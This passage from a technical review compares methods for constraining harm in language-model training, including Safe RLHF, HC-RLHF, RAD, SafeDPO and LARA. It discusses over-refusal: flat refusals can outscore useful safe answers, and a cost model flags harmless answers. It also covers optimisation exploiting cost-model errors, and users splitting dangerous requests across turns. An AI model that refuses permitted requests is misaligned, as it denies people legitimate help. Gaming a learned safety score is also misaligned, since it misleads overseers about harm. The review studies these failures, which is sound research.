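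Counting an answer's cost only when it is above zero would remove this credit and make the average in the first row 0.5. But harmless answers would still lower the average. If only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, complying every time would give an average of just 0.01.

### Stricter limits on the average

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the multiplier with a penalty equal to a fixed weight times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if the weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest reward. For rewards between 0 and 10, a weight of 1,000 guarantees an excess of at most 0.01. In practice, they chose a moderate weight by experiment.

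Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that "certifiable" refers to an average here too. Their cost score runs from 0 to 1, which removes the negative costs but also caps how much one answer can count. A limit of 0.05 on the average cost would allow 50 answers in every 1,000 to get the worst possible score. On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred their model to Safe RLHF 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. They had changed both the penalty and the cost model, so this result doesn't show which change helped.

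An average harm score measured on a sample of prompts may also differ from the true average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, the method adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the measured harm score to make the constraint pessimistic. It then tests the finished model on held-out prompts and accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on its average harm score is within the limit.

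Suppose a model's answers have an average harm score of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 5, the limit is zero, and the designer accepts a 10% risk of approving a model whose true average exceeds the limit. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound on the average is about −0.1, so the model passes. With 400 prompts and the same measured average, the bound is about 0.12, so the method returns no model.

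In 30 trials with a tolerated risk of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that was over the limit. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a method with a true failure rate of 9.5% would have no failures in one of every 20 sets of 30 trials. In single runs at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

The guarantee covers only the average learned cost, and it assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues also treat a cost of zero as the boundary between safe and harmful answers, but nothing in their training objective puts the boundary there. They trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the terms that Safe RLHF uses to fix the scale.

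### Limits on the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, a method that compares the distributions of two models' costs rather than only their averages. It sorts the costs of the new model's answers and a reference model's answers from least to most harmful, then compares them rank by rank. The reductions in cost must average at least κ, which was 10 in the experiments. Designers can give some ranks more weight, for example by counting only the worst 5%.

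With equal weights, the constraint includes improvements but not deteriorations. Suppose all the reference model's answers have a cost of 0, and a new model lowers the cost to −11 for 99% of answers but raises it to 500 for the rest. The improvements average 10.89 over all answers, so the new model passes even though 1% of its answers are far worse. If only the worst 5% of answers were included, the improvements would average 8.8 and the model would fail. Chittepu and colleagues note that their guarantee requires the deteriorations to vanish, and report that these typically approach zero as training converges.

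The table compares three versions of RAD with Safe RLHF. The trained cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe. HarmBench is a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Model | Safe answers | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% | 12% | 68% |
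| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, worst answers only | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |

The version that counts only the worst answers had a higher average harm score than Safe RLHF but a lower score among its worst answers. A limit on the average score would therefore have favored Safe RLHF. The worst-answers version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the version with exponentially rising weights was about as helpful.

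### Safety without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. SafeDPO adapts this method and, as *Suan* (2026) explains, uses data in which each answer is also labelled safe or unsafe. If people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two so that the safe answer is treated as the preferred one. It also adds a safety margin to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. *BSO* (2026) describes this margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective.

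The swap ranks safety above helpfulness within each pair. There is no cost budget to choose, but the labels don't record how harmful an answer is. A mildly unsafe answer and a catastrophic one are both ranked below a safe one. Some related methods keep an explicit trade-off. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists C-DPO, which combines direct preference training with an adaptive multiplier.

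Developers can also leave the model's weights alone and apply the constraint when it writes. This is the idea of LARA, from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. In its simplest form, the model writes several answers and a program picks the one with the highest R − λC. A search on a small set of prompts fixes λ in advance. Take three possible answers to a risky question:

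| Answer | R | C | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and harmful | 6 | 8 | **6** | 1.2 | −10 |
| Careful and useful | 4 | −2 | 4 | **5.2** | 8 |
| Flat refusal | 1 | −6 | 1 | 4.6 | **13** |

The program picks the harmful answer when the harm score has no weight and the refusal when the weight is too high. For a small Llama model, the search selected a weight of 0.6, and the researchers also tried 2 as a deliberately excessive value.

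The search is easy because a higher λ never raises the expected cost. LARA's objective also penalizes departures from the original model's answers. Like the entropy bonus discussed earlier, this penalty gives each λ a single best policy. In theory, then, a well-chosen fixed weight can match an adaptive multiplier. Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier still outperformed seven fixed weights, perhaps because none of the seven was close enough to the best value or because adjusting the weight changed how training proceeded.

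LARA performed best when the best of several answers was selected. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, according to separately trained reward and cost models. Safe RLHF still had the best overall trade-off.

Chittepu and colleagues also applied LARA to programs that steer the model one token, or word fragment, at a time. Such a program has to score unfinished text, which is a task for a value function. The most successful program learned to predict the eventual score from a partial answer. Another, which scored partial answers with a reward model meant for complete ones, did poorly. With token-by-token steering, the calibrated λ is only a heuristic and no longer ensures that the expected cost meets the limit.

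### Staying within the limit during training

A multiplier method may break its limit many times before it converges. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every model that runs during training to meet the limit, including the slightly altered copies they use to explore. They maximise

expected helpfulness + η·ln(margin),

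where the margin is the distance between expected harmlessness and its required level. The second term's pull away from the limit is proportional to η/margin. It is 100 times as strong at a margin of 0.01 as at a margin of 1. No update may use up more than half of the remaining margin. The method needs a starting model that already meets the limit, and its guarantee holds with high probability.

On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a multiplier method exceeded the harm limit in 43.5% of its updates, while the new method never did. The new method raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, and the multiplier method reached 2.94. The multiplier method's versions that met the limit still averaged 2.86, so the new method's protection came with lower helpfulness.

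The experiment differs greatly from ordinary training because Chen and colleagues adjusted only eight parameters. They also simulated the human judges with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. Each iteration used about 524,000 simulated judgements, or about 157 million over the full 300 iterations. In their theory, halving the permitted error multiplies the leading term in the number of judgements by 256. The limit still applies to an average, so a model can meet it throughout training and produce harmful answers the whole time.

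### Errors in the cost model

All of these limits depend on human judgements of harm, and most apply to a learned score. HC-RLHF, RAD and LARA trained their cost models on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness, so the models probably share its gaps. Harms outside the annotators' categories have no reliable effect on the score. Safe RLHF also covers only single exchanges, so a user could split a dangerous request into several questions, each with an answer that looks harmless on its own.

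The scores are also imperfect where they apply. Safe RLHF's cost models identified the more harmful of two answers 74% to 76% of the time. They separated safe answers from unsafe ones with 95.6% accuracy in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. Accuracy would fall like this if training removed the harms that the cost model detects and left the others. The adversarial prompts added to the data in the second round could also explain the drop.

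Pandit and colleagues identify a conflict in the training objective between safety labels and comparisons. Five answers to one prompt provide five labels but ten comparisons. Even if all five answers are safe, the comparisons push up the harm score of the least harmless one. Pandit and colleagues construct an example in which that score ends up in the unsafe range. Removing the comparisons avoids this conflict. HC-RLHF instead removes the labels, which leaves the score's zero point undefined.

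Pandit and colleagues also found that Safe RLHF's cost model scored safe answers as unsafe when they contained alarming words. It gave an unsafe score of 0.80 to an answer advising a novelist that picking a lock without a lockpick was unrealistic, and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. It even gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". They trained a replacement on 2,500 labelled examples, including safe answers with sensitive words, and it rated both answers as safe.

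Optimisation can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose a cost model wrongly passes 3% of harmful answers, and a program drafts 16 answers and picks the most helpful one that passes. If all 16 are harmful and the errors are independent, at least one passes 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning searches through many more answers, although the usual penalty for departing from the original model limits the search.

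Evaluations can hide this problem when they use the same score as training or a related one. On 120 prompts designed to bypass safeguards, the Safe RLHF model gave 98 unsafe answers and Pandit and colleagues' model gave 14. But Pandit and colleagues judged the answers with the cost model they had used to train their own model.

When LARA steered generation token by token, GPT-4o-mini rated its answers as less harmful at higher values of λ. When LARA instead picked the best of several complete answers, raising or lowering λ clearly changed the harm scores from Safe RLHF's cost model but hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to GPT-4o-mini conflating helpfulness with harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the trained models. Alternatively, a higher λ may select for features that lower the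 learned cost without reducing harm much. These results don't show which explanation is correct.

One possible defence is to assume the harm score is wrong. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to perform well under the worst objective within a chosen distance of the estimated one. The designer still has to guess how large the error could be and what form it takes. The paper's experiment on language-model safety mainly tests whether the algorithm converges.

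### Refusing harmless requests

A harm score can also make a model refuse too much. Because safe answers have negative costs, a flat refusal can gain an advantage over a useful answer that is already safe, as in the LARA example. A stricter average limit strengthens this incentive.

Pandit and colleagues tested the cost models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Human judges gave Safe RLHF's answers a score of 0.89, where 1 means appropriate behaviour throughout. Safe RLHF's own cost model gave them 0.07, because it classed most of the appropriate answers as harmful. The replacement model gave them 0.91.

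Training on the faulty score did not make the policy refuse constantly. The human judges found that the new policy responded appropriately to 225 of the harmless prompts, compared with 221 for Safe RLHF. A likely reason is that the faulty model also penalised refusals. It accepted only 14 refusals of harmful requests, while the human judges accepted 179, so refusing gave the policy little advantage.

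The replacement could cause over-refusal in a different way. Its labelling rule counts any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. For example, it labels accurate lock-picking instructions unsafe even when a novelist asks for them.

### Agents that take many steps

Costs accumulate over a whole trajectory when a model acts repeatedly, so the single-answer simplification no longer holds. Most of the evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Physical AI* (2026) cites SafeVLA as an extension of constrained training to these models.

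*SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a model inside a learned simulation of the robot's surroundings. It compares the robot's attempts separately on reward and on cost, then combines the results with an adaptive multiplier. If it first combined raw reward and cost with a fixed weight, an attempt that exceeded the cost budget could still rank above the others because of a very high reward. The multiplier responds to the average cost of a batch, so a low-cost attempt can still offset a high-cost one.

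*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) uses a stricter rule that rewards an agent only if its whole trajectory stays within the limit. Its language-model application limits the length of the model's reasoning, not harm. This work leaves open how well a learned harm score would constrain an agent that browses the web or runs code, where many steps that each look harmless can add up to a harmful outcome.

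### What the laboratories describe

Older accounts of how leading laboratories trained their models mostly describe other ways of balancing helpfulness and safety. Chittepu and colleagues describe two approaches from 2022 that each used a single reward model. OpenAI's model learned the trade-off from human preferences, while Anthropic's learned it from separate sets of helpfulness and safety data. Later systems from DeepMind and OpenAI combined the outputs of separate models. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported training on adversarial prompts, which changes the training data but sets no limit on harm.

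Meta's Llama 2 (2023) comes closest to a constraint, but descriptions of it differ. Dai and colleagues say its developers had to adjust the weights between reward and cost by hand. Chittepu and colleagues list it once among systems that combine two scores and once among those that use the safety model as a constraint. None of these descriptions includes a stated budget for expected harm with an adaptive multiplier to enforce it. The accounts date from 2022 to 2024, so they don't show how the laboratories train their current models.
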